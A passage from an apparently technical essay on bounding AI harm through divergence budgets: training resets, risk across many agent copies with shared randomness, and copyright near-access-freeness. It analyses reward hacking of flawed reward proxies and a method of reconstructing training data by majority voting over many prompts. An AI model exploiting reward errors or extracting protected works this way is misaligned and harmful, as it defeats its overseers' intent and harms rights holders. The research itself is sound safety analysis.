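The sum is so small because KL divergence averages log ratios over the current model's replies, and in the early rounds the model almost never gives the rewarded reply. Max divergence avoids this problem because, for any single reply, the log ratios of successive rounds add up exactly to its log ratio relative to the original model. In this example they are at most 2.3 nats per round and total 20. Developers who want the benefits of resets could therefore keep a running total of the max divergences, or retain the original model and apply a fixed cap relative to it whenever the system is in use.

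Such a cap would remove part of the reason for resetting. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training with a fixed reference can stall even when the original model finds a best answer in six attempts or fewer on average. In the paper's example, the expected reward keeps rising, but the probability of the best answer first falls almost to zero and takes exponentially many steps to recover. A strong penalty prevents this fall but also keeps the model far from the best policy. With resets, developers can use a strong penalty in every round and still eventually reach the best policy, at least in the paper's simplified models. "Best" here means highest reward, so if the reward is a flawed proxy, resets lead toward the outcome that an optimization budget is supposed to prevent.

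Resets may still make training safer in ordinary cases. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model often exploits errors in its reward by settling on a narrow peak, where a small change in behaviour would lower the score sharply. In the paper's experiments, resets led to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate, and this improved a model trained to write summaries. The paper doesn't claim that the reward is always correct in flat regions. Its measurements also concern typical replies, so they can't replace the limit on rare harm that a reset removes.

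### Many copies at once

The risks of running many copies of an agent combine like those of successive decisions. Suppose 1,000 copies each make one decision at q = 0.1. If any copy can cause the harm by itself, the group's expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if all 1,000 copies followed the base policy.

If the harm requires all 1,000 copies to act together, the ratios multiply and the factor is 10^1,000. The copies don't need to communicate to cause such harm. For example, if every branch of a bank approves its largest loans on the same morning, the bank may run out of money even though no branch knew what the others were doing.

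Many harms lie between these extremes. Suppose a theft requires any three copies to make a certain payment, which a clerk makes with probability one in 100,000. With 1,000 independent clerks, there are about 166 million possible groups of three, so the expected number of groups in which all three make the payment is about 1.7×10^−7. An agent is at most ten times as likely as a clerk to make the payment, so the expected number with agents is at most 10^3 times as large, or 1.7×10^−4. As before, the exponent is the number of choices the harm depends on. This bound holds if the copies choose independently and don't change each other's situations.

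Operators who can't rule out harm that only the whole group of copies could cause have to give all the copies one shared budget. If 1,000 copies share 13.8 nats, each can make a single choice with q = 0.986. The theorems on concurrent composition suggest that interleaving the copies' decisions uses no extra budget.

Capping each copy separately is not enough if the copies share their source of randomness. In the complaints example, a clerk sends a refund with a voucher 1% of the time, and a 0.1-quantilizer does so 10% of the time. Two independent quantilizers both send vouchers with probability 0.01, which is 100 times the two clerks' probability of 0.0001. If the quantilizers use the same random numbers, they always make the same choice, so both send vouchers with probability 0.1. That is 1,000 times the clerks' probability, although each copy is still within its own cap. The cap must therefore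 apply to the probability of each copy's choice given what the others have chosen.

The baseline must also cover the clerks as a group. A good record for one clerk at a time is little evidence about 1,000 clerks who all respond within seconds, because no retailer has ever had such a staff. Operators must count runs of the whole group when they apply the 3/N rule to harm that requires the whole group.

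### A ratio cap for copyright

Copyright researchers have proposed a guarantee of almost the same form, and their debate shows what repeated use does to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a model reproduces a work from its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" model that has never had access to that work. A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x, every output y and every protected work C,

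P(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

The safe model corresponds to the base policy, and k is the budget in bits. A copy of C is at most 2^k times as likely as it would be from a model that could produce it only by coincidence. There is also a version based on KL divergence.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train one model on each half. The final model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. This resembles the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues, but it rescales the probabilities instead of asking for help. If each model recites a different memorized work half the time and the two otherwise agree, the final model never recites either work, and k is 1 bit.

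The budgets in this work are much larger than any that would control a catastrophe. With language models of 350 million parameters, the average k was at most 0.23 bits per token. Over a 500-token passage this adds up to 114 bits, a factor of about 2×10^34. Vyas and colleagues argue that such a factor can be acceptable, because a model without access to a passage is extremely unlikely to produce it. They measured an average uncertainty of 3.2 bits per token, which would make the probability of a 500-token passage around 2^−1,600. A one-in-a-billion catastrophe has a probability of about 2^−30, and an average k of 0.23 would use up those 30 bits in about 130 tokens.

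Near access-freeness sets a cap for each prompt but no budget for all of a user's prompts together. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that, for any k above zero, a model can satisfy the definition and still let a user reconstruct all of its training data through enough prompts. The principle is the same as in the repeated coin-tossing survey. Suppose the safe model answers a yes-or-no question with a fair coin, and the real model gives the true answer slightly more often, as far as k = 0.1 allows. A single answer is then right only 53.6% of the time, but a majority vote over about 1,850 answers is right 99.9% of the time.

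This result is consistent with the per-prompt theorem because, by the composition theorem, 1,850 answers at 0.1 bits each allow a total of 185 bits, which is more than enough to reveal one fact. Cohen reports that other critics question the definition's legal basis, since it may be no defence that a copier could have found the work elsewhere. They also doubt that developers can remove every duplicate and derivative of a work from half of a huge training set. Cohen adds that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

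Cohen's solution is to train the model with differential privacy. The privacy loss occurs only once, during training, and everything users do with the finished model is post-processing, so the guarantee covers any number of prompts. The guarantee requires that each protected work influence at most one item in the training data. The limit is also loose. A user's chance of copying is at most roughly e^ε × N times what it would be with a model that had no access to the work, where N is the number of protected works in the data. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, this factor is about 30 million.

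Operators of a mild optimizer could similarly optimize once, before deployment, instead of in every copy. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 versions of its complaints software, each imitating a different trusted clerk. It picks one at random from the 100 highest-rated versions and installs it in every branch, with no further optimization. Any consequence, including one that needs all the branches, is then at most ten times as likely as if the retailer had picked at random from all 1,000. Adding branches or years doesn't increase this factor. But the baseline is now a randomly chosen version installed in every branch, with whatever risk that carries, and each trial of that baseline is a complete deployment.
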